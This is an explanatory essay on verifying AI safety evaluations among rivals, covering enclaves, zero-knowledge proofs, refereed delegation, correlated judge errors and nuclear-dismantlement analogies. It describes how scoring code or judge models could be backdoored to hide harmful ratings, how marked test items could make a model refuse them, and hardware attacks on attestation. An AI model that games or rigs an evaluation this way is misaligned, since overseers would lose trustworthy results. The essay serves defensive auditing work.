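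In January, Brundage and colleagues wrote that this technique needed to become significantly more efficient before it would be practical for frontier models. Trask and colleagues now say that the main obstacle is the human work of legal agreements and code review. But they took their figure for the computing overhead, less than 5 per cent, from a 2023 Nvidia article rather than from the pilot, and they expect larger models to need many linked machines.

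PySyft runs code only after both parties have approved it. But the code that runs or scores a model may be secret. A party can therefore black out parts of its code, and a companion program checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list. The listed functions are basic operations, such as adding two arrays of numbers, that can't send data out of the enclave.

This can prevent leaks, but it doesn't show that the hidden code gives the right answer. Code needs only a few comparisons and additions to drop 41 harmful ratings, or to recognise a marked request and steer the model towards refusing it. An auditor should therefore not accept blacked-out scoring code. In the AILuminate test, AVERI decrypted the model's replies and had its own staff evaluate them, so Google did not control the scoring.

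Trask and colleagues acknowledge that the pilot left some things unverified. Some of Google's proprietary code stayed in the enclave uninspected because rewriting it with open-source functions would have taken too much work. AVERI knowingly accepted this. Outsiders also can't reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system, because the build process needs private signing keys. Google's own services signed and checked the attestation.

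An enclave's guarantee depends on the cloud company and the chip maker not working together against the user. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud company and the company under test. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) says that Google cannot see the evaluator's prompts. It would be more accurate to say that Google could see them only by subverting its own service or hiding something in its own code. The enclave still protects the prompts better than a promise not to log them, particularly against accidental leaks.

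### Attacks on the hardware

Researchers regularly find ways to break enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues cite attacks that use patterns in encrypted memory to reveal secrets, attacks that interrupt a program at chosen moments, and a 2025 attack that makes two memory addresses point to the same location. When a manufacturer can fix such a flaw with new firmware, auditors can reject attestations from chips running older versions.

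Physical attacks are harder to fix. In 2025 researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could attach a cheap device between the processor and its memory, and in some cases recover the keys that sign attestations. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not designed to stop such attacks. The attacks are a serious problem if the test runs on the developer's own machines, because the developer has the physical access needed to carry them out.

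A stolen signing key is worse than stolen data, because whoever holds it can sign a report for any program and any result. If the auditor accepts reports from any chip of a given type, a forger could use a key from a different genuine chip of that type. The auditor should therefore specify in advance which chip will run the test, preferably one in a data centre that neither the builder nor the developer controls. Repeating the test on hardware from several vendors would make the result harder to forge, though Schnabl and colleagues warn that one broken enclave is enough to leak the secrets.

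Ordinary mistakes are also a risk. ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, considers enclaves very difficult to use securely. Programmers have to harden their software against attacks from the host machine and make sure it receives secrets only after a successful attestation. ANSSI says mature software for combining these steps is lacking.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof replaces the chip's signature with mathematics. The prover shows that it knows some secret data w for which

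C(x, w) = y

Here C is the calculation, x is the public input and y is the public result. For a judge model, w would be the weights, x an answer to rate, and y the rating. The verifier learns that the judge gives this rating but nothing else about the weights.

To produce the proof, software rewrites the calculation as additions and multiplications of remainders after division by a large prime number. Some steps in a neural network, such as replacing every negative number with zero, don't fit this form. For those, the prover shows that each input-output pair appears in a table prepared in advance.

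The prover then encodes the whole calculation as polynomials, and the verifier checks them at random points. This works because two different polynomials of degree d agree at no more than d points. If d is a million and there are about 2²⁵⁴ points to choose from, a false polynomial has less than one chance in 10⁷⁰ of passing a single random check.

Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues built a system for using such proofs in audits (*Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, 2025). In their example, a bank must show that its credit scores come from an approved model without revealing the model. The bank commits to the model with a hash, and each proof shows that the committed model produced a given score from an approved input.

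In their measurements, producing a proof for a model with only 110 weights took about 0.6 seconds, more than 100,000 times as long as the 4.7 microseconds needed to run the model. Checking the proof took only 0.16 seconds. Five image models with between 0.4 million and 3.5 million weights each took about 7.8 seconds per proof. The software had padded all five calculations to the same length, so these times don't show how model size affects proof time.

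Scaramuzza and colleagues name proving time as the main bottleneck for large models, and their comparison of published methods gives no figure for a full zero-knowledge proof of a language model's output. The closest is 22.1 seconds for a single token from Llama-2-7B, with a system called Priveri. Priveri divides the calculation among several parties, who must not collude, and inserts test inputs to detect cheating. This gives statistical evidence, which is weaker than a proof. At 22.1 seconds per token, 1,000 replies of 300 tokens each would take about 77 days. A judge that writes one word about each reply would need about six hours, plus the time to process the replies.

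Sampling makes proofs more practical. In the worked example, the firm could commit to all 1,000 ratings and then prove 100 that the auditor picks at random. As with re-scoring, the sample would almost certainly include at least one of 41 ratings that somebody had changed after the judge gave them. The proof shows only that the judge produced the rating, so a rating the judge got wrong would still pass. One failed proof would therefore be strong evidence of tampering, unlike one miss in a re-scored sample. The main exception is a borderline rating, which could change because proof software rounds the model's numbers slightly.

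Scaramuzza and colleagues stress that proofs shift trust rather than remove it. The auditor no longer has to trust the bank but must trust the cryptography and the link between the hash and the model. They also assume that nobody has tampered with the proof software or the computer it runs on. Some proof systems begin with a setup that generates secret numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. The proof software is therefore also part of the evaluation tool, with its own developers and imported packages.

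A proof, like the audit certificate for a compressed model, may be about a model that nobody uses. The bank could commit to the approved model and run a different one for its customers. Scaramuzza and colleagues suggest attesting the running service to close this gap.

### A valid certificate for a backdoored tool

If the firm's scoring code contains a condition that skips 41 harmful ratings, an enclave will still hash the code, run it exactly as written and sign a true statement that this tool, applied to this model, counted 19 harmful answers. A zero-knowledge proof would also be valid, because the calculation C includes the condition. Both methods show that a particular tool ran as written, which does not rule out a backdoor in the tool.

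Attestation supports the first and last of the four parts of the auditor's claim, that the right program ran and that nobody altered the output. It doesn't show that the source code has no backdoor or that the judge has no trigger.

In the lottery case, attestations from the drawing machines would have exposed the swap, because Tipton's altered file would have had a different hash from the file the association submitted for review. But if he had put the same code in the submitted file and the reviewer had missed it, the hashes would have matched and the attestations would not have exposed the rigging.

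Secrecy can make such a backdoor harder to find, because nobody can re-score the model's answers if the enclave releases only the final count. The auditor should therefore insist that the enclave also release a random sample of requests and replies to people bound to secrecy, even though this means retiring those requests.

The certificate also needs a statement from someone the auditor trusts who has inspected the tool with that hash. This person has to see what others may not, so review under secrecy is necessary even with the strongest cryptography. For the worked example, the inspector would:

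1. Read the source code and all 1,000 requests, and rebuild the program.
2. Run known-answer tests on the complete tool.
3. Sign a report that lists the hash of every file inspected and says what the inspection did not cover.

The auditor then compares the hashes in the inspector's report with those in the attestation. If they match, the inspected tool is the one that ran. The judge's weights remain an exception, so people should still score a sample of the answers. After any update to the tool, the inspector has to examine the changes and sign a new report.

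According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure cloud already offers a confidential service with a public policy listing the approved versions of the model, its software and its standing instructions. The paper proposes the same approach for public research funding, where applicants may have to accept a score from an AI model they can't examine. An enclave can enforce such a list, but a person has to decide what belongs on it. The build process also needs inspection, and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* lists the environment for developing and building the enclave's software as a main component of such a system.

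Attestation lets many auditors rely on the same careful inspection for every later run of the same files, as long as they trust the inspector and the hardware. Without attestation, each auditor would have to check that the inspected tool was the one that tested the model.

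## Comparing tools built by parties that distrust one another

An inspector's report helps only those who trust the inspector. Two rival governments, or a model developer and its main competitor, may not find an inspector they both trust. Each side can instead build its own evaluation tool, test the same model with both tools and compare the results. Neither side then has to read the other's source code, but they still have to agree on what the tools should measure.

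### From a shared specification to a settled result

For the worked example, two parties could proceed as follows:

1. They agree on a written specification. It defines a harmful answer, sets the threshold of 20 and says how to resolve disagreements. Each party writes 500 of the 1,000 requests.
2. Each party builds its own tool, with its own running program, scoring code and judge model.
3. Each party publishes a hash of its finished tool. Only then does the developer name the model it is submitting and publish a hash of that too.
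4. The parties exchange requests, and each tool sends all 1,000 to the model.
5. The parties compare the ratings item by item.
6. They resolve each disagreement by the agreed rule. For example, people who work for neither party might re-score the disputed answers without seeing the tools' ratings.

The hash in the third step prevents a party from adjusting its tool after seeing how the model behaves. A builder could still guess the model's name in advance, so code names remain useful. Splitting the requests helps reveal marked test items, because if one party had marked its 500 requests so that the model would refuse them, the model would do much better on those than on the other 500.

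Comparing only the totals is not enough, because two tools can both report 15 harmful answers and mean different ones.

A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so the two tools will collect slightly different replies. Each tool should therefore score both sets of replies. This also helps to locate a backdoor. The table shows an example in which the first tool is rigged and the model gives 60 harmful answers. The example ignores honest mistakes and random variation.

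| Replies collected by | Ratings made by | Count if the first tool's scoring is rigged | Count if the first tool's running program is rigged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tool | First tool | 19 | 19 |
| First tool | Second tool | 60 | 19 |
| Second tool | First tool | 19 | 60 |
| Second tool | Second tool | 60 | 60 |

Real judges also make mistakes that no backdoor causes. Suppose, as before, that each judge misses ten of the 60 harmful answers and wrongly flags ten harmless ones, and that the two judges' mistakes are unrelated. Two tools without backdoors would then disagree on about 36 answers. If a backdoor also makes the first tool rate as "harmless" 41 of the 50 harmful answers its judge caught, the tools disagree on about 64. In about 52 of those cases, the first tool says "harmless" and the second says "harmful", whereas disagreements between two tools without backdoors would split roughly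 evenly between the two directions. Re-scoring 64 answers takes a little over five hours, compared with 17 for a random sample of 200.

### One honest tool or an honest majority

Detecting a false rating requires only one tool that has no backdoor. If nine of ten tools rate the same harmful answer as safe and the tenth rates it correctly, the parties will see the disagreement, but they won't know which rating is right.

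Some safety systems act on a disagreement without determining which program is wrong. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two from the 1980s. The Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much. Swedish State Railways turned the signals red if its two programs disagreed. An auditor could similarly refuse to pass a model until all the tools agree, but any party could then block a rival's model by building a tool that disagrees.

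A majority vote is reliable only if most of the tools are honest. If up to f tools may be corrupt, the parties need at least 2f + 1 tools in total, so that at least f + 1 honest ones can outvote the corrupt ones. A vote among three tools can therefore tolerate one corrupt tool, and a vote among five can tolerate two. If the parties only need to detect corruption, f + 1 tools are enough.

When the parties vote on a total, they should take the median, because honest tools rarely report exactly the same number. With 2f + 1 tools, at most f of them corrupt, the median has f results on either side, so the corrupt tools are too few to move it above the highest honest result or below the lowest.

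### When one party wants a pass and the other a fail

Suppose the developer builds one tool and a competitor builds the other. The developer's tool hides harmful answers when that would produce a pass, and the competitor's tool adds false ones when that would produce a fail. Ignoring honest mistakes again, this is what happens to two different models:

| Harmful answers | Developer's tool | Competitor's tool | Disputed answers | What people find |
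|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 19 | 60 | 41 | All 41 are harmful, so the model fails |
| 12 | 12 | 20 | 8 | All eight are harmless, so the model passes |

Both verdicts are correct even though neither builder is honest. The competitor has no reason to hide a harmful answer and the developer has no reason to invent one, so comparing the two tools' ratings exposes the false ones.

A third, honest tool would let the parties settle the first case by vote, even if the competitor's tool also added eight false ratings. The three totals would be 19, 60 and 68, and the median would be the honest tool's 60. Two corrupt tools out of three is more than the 2f + 1 rule allows, but that rule covers the worst case, in which all the corrupt tools shift the total in the same direction.

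The competitor could still cause trouble by flagging hundreds of harmless answers, since reviewers would have to read them all. The specification could require a party to pay for this review if the reviewers overturn its ratings. More seriously, the two sides' interests may not conflict. For example, two developers who test each other's models might both prefer lenient tests.

### Narrowing a dispute to a single step

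People have to settle disagreements about whether an answer is harmful, but the parties may also disagree about what a computer did. Suppose they agree on one judge model and each runs it on its own machines. One party reports that the judge rated an answer "harmful", and the other reports that it rated the same answer "harmless". At least one of them has not run the judge correctly, and a referee can find out which without running the whole judge.

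This method is called refereed delegation. Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025), in *Verde*, credit it to Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, who published it in 2013. It works as follows:

1. Each party records the state of its computation after every step, meaning everything in the computer's memory, and can supply a hash of any state. The parties agree on the starting state but not on the final one.
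2. The referee asks both for the hash of the state halfway through. If the two hashes match, the parties diverged in the second half. Otherwise they diverged in the first.
3. The referee halves the disputed part again and again until one step remains. The parties agree on the state before this step and disagree on the state after it.
4. The referee carries out that one step and sees who is wrong.

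Searching a computation of a billion steps takes about 30 rounds, because 2³⁰ is slightly more than a billion. A dishonest party can lie about the hashes during the search, but this only changes which false step the referee finds. An honest party's steps are all correct, so the referee can never find a mistake in them.

The referee therefore reaches the right result if at least one party is honest. If all are dishonest, it exposes all but one and accepts that one's wrong result.

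Arun and colleagues adapted the method to machine learning, mainly for customers who pay others to train models. The state of a large model takes up many gigabytes, so hashing it after every step would be slow. Their protocol, Verde, first finds the training or inference step where the parties' results diverged, then the first diverging operation within that step, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. It collects hashes in batches rather than halving the search range each time, because sending fewer than 100 hashes at once is quicker than many rounds of questions. With 20 saved states per level, the parties repeat less than 6 per cent of a disputed training run.

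The referee then compares the two descriptions of the disputed operation. If the parties used different operations, the agreed design of the model shows who is wrong. If they used different inputs, earlier hashes show which input is correct. The referee has to calculate something only if the outputs differ, and the calculation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

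All this requires honest parties to get identical results, down to the last bit. Computers round after each calculation, so the order of additions can change the result. On a machine that keeps three significant figures, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100, but adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 101. Graphics chips split long sums among many processors, and different chips split them differently, so the referee could blame an honest party for a rounding difference.

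Arun and colleagues wrote a software library, RepOps, that makes every chip do additions in the same order. A Llama model with eight billion parameters took about twice as long to run with it. A one-billion-parameter version took 58 per cent longer on an A100 chip and 218 per cent longer on the smaller T4. In their introduction, the researchers put the overhead for multiplying large matrices below 30 per cent, but their benchmarks show about 35 per cent on one chip and 60 to 70 per cent on another. The library supported only 32-bit numbers and one graphics chip at a time, which rules out many large judge models. Even so, using two parties and RepOps takes less than ten times the computation of a single ordinary run, while a cryptographic proof takes at least 10,000 times as much as an ordinary run.

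Like attestation, refereed delegation cannot reveal a backdoor in the agreed program, because two honest parties who run it will get the same false rating and have nothing to dispute. It also does not work between separately built tools, because their calculations differ from the first step. The parties could use it within each tool, with several of them running the same copy, and then compare the tools' ratings item by item, but everyone who runs a tool would need its judge's weights.

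### The arithmetic of checks that fail together

Comparing two tools cannot reveal a mistake that both make. Reliability engineers call this common-cause failure when it results from a shared part, builder or blind spot. A second check helps less the more often it fails on the same things as the first.

Suppose two checks each miss a fault with probability p. Their misses have a correlation r, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. By definition,

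r = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

so

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If each check misses 10 per cent of faults and the misses are unrelated, 1 per cent of faults get past both checks. If the misses have a correlation of 0.5, 5.5 per cent get past both. The second check then catches only 45 per cent of the faults the first one missed, although it catches 90 per cent of faults overall.

With n checks, the average of their errors has a variance of p(1 − p)/n × (1 + (n − 1)r). For unrelated checks it would be p(1 − p)/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of checks, meaning the number of unrelated checks that would be equally informative:

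effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

As n grows, this approaches 1/r but never exceeds it.

| Correlation | Faults that two checks both miss, if p = 0.1 | Effective number of nine checks | Most that any number of checks can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 9 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 5 | 10 |
| 0.25 | 3.25% | 3 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 10% | 1 | 1 |

### Programs written separately to one specification

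Engineers once hoped that separately written programs would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a Pascal program from the same specification, for an imaginary missile-defence system that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The programs ranged from 327 to 1,004 lines, and each had to pass 200 tests to be accepted.

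Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random test cases and compared their output with that of a thoroughly tested reference program. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9 per cent of the time. But at least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, and eight failed together in two of those. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have led to only about 126 cases of joint failure.

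About half of the 45 faults occurred in more than one program. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot one of these cases. Using two universities did not help, since every shared fault in the preliminary analysis appeared in programs from both. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer also contained several of the shared faults.

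Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier trial elsewhere. That trial had also produced false disagreements because programs did calculations in different orders, so they gave every student the same function for comparing numbers. They warned that their result applied to one problem, and that it showed only that separate versions could help less than the theory predicted, not that they were useless.

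AI systems have made second versions much cheaper. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the 1980s specification to AI coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed together in 429 of a million further cases, compared with an expected 115. Unlike Knight and Leveson, Ron and his colleagues traced most of the errors to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

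Majority voting still reduced failures, from 387 cases for the average program to 131 for the average group of three. About two thirds of all possible groups never failed. Some of those groups may have succeeded because their programs were good rather than diverse, since two flawless programs will always outvote a third.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, found a smaller benefit. They had twelve models solve 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised the average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all the versions, that share fell below 30 per cent. The choice of model mattered much more than the programming language or the wording of the instructions.

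Parties who ask AI systems to write their tools should use different models and spend time removing ambiguities from the specification. If the specification doesn't say how to score an empty reply, for example, several builders may well make the same wrong guess.

### Nine judge models, about two votes

Judge models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The judges read 1,000 pairs of statements and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen.

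The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391. For nine judges, the formula above gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18 effective votes. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise this above about 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right 72.0 per cent of the time, compared with 71.8 per cent for the best single judge. Kohli estimated that a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, but fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 per cent of the time, so an auditor shouldn't treat them as proof.

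Using judges from different companies did little to reduce the correlation between them. Pairs from the same family had correlations of about 0.44, compared with an average of 0.39 for pairs from different families, and the highest correlation, 0.60, was between Claude and Gemini. Asking the judges to reason step by step made things slightly worse. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between these judges and independent ones, excluding one unstable method.

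People disagree about many of these statements, so some of the "errors" may be defensible minority opinions. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80 per cent of annotators agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. Results were similar for two other sets of statements and for a test where judges chose the better of two answers. None of these tasks involved rating harm, and newer models may behave differently.

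If the figure of 0.391 applied to the worked example, two honest judges that each miss ten of the 60 harmful answers would miss about five of the same ones. If their errors were unrelated, they would miss fewer than two of the same ones. Answers that both judges miss don't appear in the list of disagreements, so the parties should also have people re-score a random sample of the answers on which the tools agree.

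### Where the figure of 5.9 per cent comes from

Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, use similar mathematics to argue that auditors should grade their independence on a scale. In the case behind their best-known figure, a company's audit team checks one AI agent with a second agent from the same model family, and finds and reports 5.9 per cent of the faults it could in principle detect.

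Nobody measured this. It follows from three numbers that Ghanem and Al-Bander chose:

- Each agent misses 10 per cent of faults.
- In 90 per cent of those misses, both agents fail for the same reason. This share is called the beta factor, a term from reliability engineering.
- The audit team reports 60 per cent of what the second agent finds.

Common causes therefore make both agents miss 9 per cent of all faults. Of the remaining 91 per cent, each agent must miss about 1.1 per cent to bring its total to 10 per cent, and both miss about 0.01 per cent. Together the agents miss about 9.01 per cent of all faults, so the second agent catches only 9.9 per cent of what the first one missed. Multiplying that by 0.6 gives 5.9 per cent.

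Ghanem and Al-Bander say they assumed the numbers rather than measuring them. With other plausible values for the second and third, the result ranges from 2.0 to 15.7 per cent. The model also leaves out any checking that the human team does itself. It helps show why a second agent from the same family may add little, but the 5.9 per cent figure does not measure the performance of a real audit.

They also show that the correlation between pairs of checks is a poor guide to how larger panels perform. They converted Kohli's result, rounded to two effective votes, into a correlation of 0.44, and again assumed that each check misses 10 per cent of faults. If some faults defeat every check and the remaining misses are unrelated, all nine checks in a panel miss the same 4.64 per cent of faults. If faults instead range smoothly from easy to hard, all nine miss only 0.94 per cent. In both cases, a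 panel of two would miss about 4.9 per cent. Only testing at least three checks together on known faults can distinguish the two cases.

### Collusion and shared parts

These correlations describe unplanned mistakes, so two builders whose tools have never failed together in a thousand tests could still agree to hide the same 41 answers in the official test. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that their scale captures any collusion between the parties. Arun and colleagues say that their method needs providers who are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as they might if they rented the same data centre.

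The parties cannot prove by calculation that the builders are not colluding, but they can make collusion harder by choosing builders with opposite interests in this particular verdict. They can also register more tools than they need and roll dice to decide which ones to use. If two of six registered tools are corrupt and the parties pick three this way, there is a one in five chance that they pick both corrupt tools, which would then form a majority.

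An attacker can also corrupt two tools by tampering with a part they share, without either builder knowing. If both tools had installed the poisoned version of LiteLLM, a single attacker could have edited the replies in both. The parties can find shared parts without showing each other source code by exchanging the package names and hashes in their lock files. They can then replace whatever appears in both. They should also ask which model each judge started from, because two judges trained from one backdoored model may both inherit the backdoor.

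### Running the test on several vendors' hardware

Parties that distrust one another may also distrust different chip makers. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running their protocol separately on several vendors' chips, so that each party can later decide which attestation to trust. If someone forges a result on one vendor's hardware, an honest run on another's will contradict it.

The same arrangement makes a leak more likely, because every chip needs the model's weights and the test items. Suppose each vendor's hardware has a 5 per cent chance of being broken, independently of the others:

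| Vendors | Chance that all are broken, so a false result could go unchallenged | Chance that at least one is broken, so secrets could leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 9.75% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |

Real vendors may share suppliers or design flaws, which would make the figures in the middle column too low. Their chips may also round differently, so without something like RepOps the parties should expect a few borderline ratings to change.

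The parties can leak fewer test items by running all 1,000 requests on one vendor's hardware and repeating only a random 100 on another's, which would almost certainly expose a change to 41 ratings. This doesn't protect the weights, because the second chip needs the whole model to answer even one request. Unlike a test writer, who can replace leaked requests, a developer cannot undo a leak of its weights, so it will probably want fewer vendors than the auditor does.

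## Building one tool that rivals can all accept

The owner of a model may refuse to give several tools access to it, because each one is another chance for the model to leak. A state that treats its best models as military secrets might allow only one tool, but it would not accept one that a rival had built alone. The two sides then have to build the tool together, and each has to make sure the other has hidden nothing in it.

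Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research one of the safer areas for rivals to cooperate on, since it is unlikely to make anyone's AI more capable. But they warn that a participant in joint development could insert a "verification backdoor" and later use it to fake compliance. In the worked example, a state that helped write the scoring code could rig it so that its own models always got fewer than 20 harmful ratings. Bucknall and colleagues rate shared infrastructure and joint evaluations as harder areas for cooperation than verification research, and a joint evaluation tool involves all three.

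### Open development with bounties

Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing verification tools in the open, with public source code and large rewards for finding flaws. Neither government then has to rely on the other's reviewers, and a party that plants a backdoor risks public exposure. Each side can also rebuild the program from the published source on its own machines and compare hashes.

A bounty can fail because other buyers may pay more. A backdoor in a treaty's verification tool would be worth a great deal to the state that planted it and to any other state that discovered it, and either could outbid a million-dollar bounty. A year without claims might therefore mean that the code has no backdoor, that nobody skilled enough has looked, or that somebody has sold the discovery elsewhere.

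The parties can measure how well reviewers find backdoors. A neutral body could plant 20 harmless test backdoors in a copy of the code that isn't used for real audits. If reviewers find 18 of them, they would probably miss about one in ten real backdoors that were equally well hidden. A state would presumably hide its backdoors better than that. The bounty should also cover apparent mistakes, since some may be deliberate backdoors.

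Some parts of the tool, such as the 1,000 requests, must stay secret. The parties could publish the judge's weights, but anyone could then search for phrases that make it give wrong verdicts. No bounty can rule out a backdoor of the kind that Goldwasser and colleagues proved undetectable. Checking the published source code also doesn't verify the chips that run it. Open development works well for the running program and the scoring code, and much less well for everything else.

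### A machine that shows only yes or no

Arms-control researchers have worked on the hardware problem since the late 1980s. A future treaty might require an inspector to confirm that an object in a sealed container is a nuclear warhead before its owner dismantles it. The warhead's radiation would be good evidence, but a full measurement would also reveal design secrets. Researchers therefore proposed the information barrier, a detector and computer that analyse the radiation internally and show only whether the object passes, for example with a green or red light.

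The host fears that the machine measuring its warhead will leak the measurement, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged the machine. As a researcher told Princeton Engineering's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019), a party that owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the surroundings "can design a machine that always gives you a green light". Either fear alone is fairly easy to deal with by letting whoever has it build and keep the machine. But both parties want to be the last to handle the machine before the measurement. Afterwards, the inspector would like to take it apart to see whether it worked properly, while the host doesn't want it to leave because its memory may contain secret data.

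An evaluation tool in a rival's data centre creates the same conflict. It has to process the model's weights, which are secret, and reveal only its verdict, which corresponds to the green light.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) reviews the machines that researchers had built to inspect warheads. One of them, developed to support a joint programme of the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency, used five computers to check six properties of a warhead. A later American version ran on Windows XP. Most of the projects aimed for simplicity, and most failed to achieve it. Kütt and Glaser conclude that in thirty years nobody had demonstrated a machine that a host would allow near a real warhead and whose result an inspector would believe.

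### What Britain and Norway learned

Britain and Norway began working on the problem together in 2007. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and Britain must not help it acquire any, so the two countries had to design everything without discussing how a warhead works. Their 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*, describes the information barrier they built, a battery-powered device made from ordinary commercial components. It checks whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 is above an agreed threshold, which indicates weapons-grade material. It does not show the ratio, because a host may regard that as secret.

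The device worked in the laboratory. In 2012 the team tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland, with European nuclear inspectors present. They then improved its accuracy and tested it again in 2014 on standard samples. The team also wrote the software twice, once in the programming language Ada and once in assembly code, which is much closer to the machine's instructions, to see which version would be easier to check. But the two governments described the device as a research tool and said several factors would make it difficult to use in a real inspection.

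They also rehearsed inspections between two invented countries, Torland, which had nuclear weapons, and Luvania, which did not. In 2008 and 2009 Norway played Torland and British inspectors visited. According to the UK government, the 2009 visit was about dismantling one imaginary warhead.

The countries swapped roles in December 2010 for an exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, under real security and safety rules. The hosts would not provide plans of the building or explain how the warhead containers were made. The Norwegian inspectors therefore couldn't judge whether their seals and radiation detector would work on the containers, or whether something in the building could cause a false reading. They left without a suitable inspection plan. Fire and explosives regulations also cut their time inside and made it harder for them to talk to one another.

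An AI auditor could face similar obstacles in a rival's data centre. Even if the tool has no backdoor, the auditor needs to know what it is connected to, who can enter the room and which other machines could answer in the model's place. Britain and Norway concluded that the parties should settle such questions in detailed procedures before any visit, because a host who has to improvise will refuse whatever looks risky. They also recommended starting a joint design by fully specifying the data to collect, the analysis, the hardware and the software, and protecting the equipment from the time it is delivered until it is removed.

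Joint work can also fail because the parties disagree about who may check what. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes a separate rehearsal that the United States and Britain held in 2010 and 2011. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement*, the monitoring side did not expect to have to justify its checks of the equipment. The host expected an equal say in them, partly because a badly handled check could make it look as if it were cheating. The monitors found the host's questions controlling, and their refusal to answer made the host doubt their sincerity. These disagreements arose between close allies in an exercise, so real rivals should agree in writing on who may open the machine, when, and who else may watch.

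### Vintage electronics

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the machine so simple that both sides could understand all of it. They used an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s whose processor, the 6502, was designed in the 1970s. The 6502 has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor. Enthusiasts have photographed the chip, worked out its complete circuit and built a working replica from separate transistors.

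The chip's age matters as much as its simplicity. A processor made forty years ago could hardly contain a backdoor for defeating an inspection machine that nobody had yet designed. Wheeler made the same point about choosing a second compiler after an attack.

The machine compares each object with a template, a measurement of a reference object that the inspector trusts, such as a warhead picked at random from its missile. It records 262,144 gamma rays, sorts them into 12 energy bands and calculates

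χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

Here Mᵢ is the number of gamma rays in band i for the object, Tᵢ is the number for the template, and Σ adds up the results for all 12 bands. If the template has 1,000 in a band and the object has 1,100, that band adds 10 to the total. The object passes if the total is below an agreed limit.

In the tests, the reference object was a small cobalt source and the false one was the same source with a little caesium added. Kütt and Glaser measured each 150 times, for two to three minutes each time, and the totals were clearly different. They had no warhead to test. The template would also be secret, so the machine would have to store it safely.

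The argument from age doesn't cover the whole machine. Kütt and Glaser had to design two new circuit cards, one to power the detector and one to turn its signals into numbers, and a backdoor in the second could falsify the data before the old processor received it. They published the designs of both. Factories still make the 6502, so someone cheating could fit a new, altered chip that looked like an old one. Kütt and Glaser planned to look into X-ray microscopy and ways of confirming a chip's age.

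No such computer could run a judge model. But the 1,000 ratings in the worked example take up only 125 bytes at one bit each, so an Apple IIe could count the harmful ones and compare the total with 20. That would protect the count against a rigged modern chip, though a modern chip would still have to produce the ratings.

### Choosing at random among copies

Random selection lets the inspector examine the machine's insides without taking away the one that handled the secrets. The American laboratory PNNL lists it among the easiest ways to check inspection equipment. It could work as follows:

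1. The parties build ten identical devices to a joint design, and the host checks that none of them leaks.
2. The inspector picks one at random for the measurement. It stays with the host afterwards.
3. The inspector takes the other nine away, opens them and compares them with the design.

Suppose the host has altered one of the ten devices. There is a 1/10 chance that the inspector picks that one for the measurement, in which case the host escapes detection because the other nine are clean. Otherwise, the altered device is among the nine that the inspector opens, and the inspector finds it. Altering more devices doesn't help the host, because at least one of them would always be opened.

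Opening fewer devices is cheaper but gives the host more options. If n is the number of devices, k the number altered and m the number opened, the host gets away with it with probability

(k/n) × C(n − k, m) / C(n − 1, m)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The table shows the results for ten devices if the host alters whatever number gives it the best chance.

| Devices opened | Number the host alters | Chance that the host escapes with a rigged measurement | Chance that the inspector finds an altered device |
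|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 28% | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 5 | 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% | 90% |

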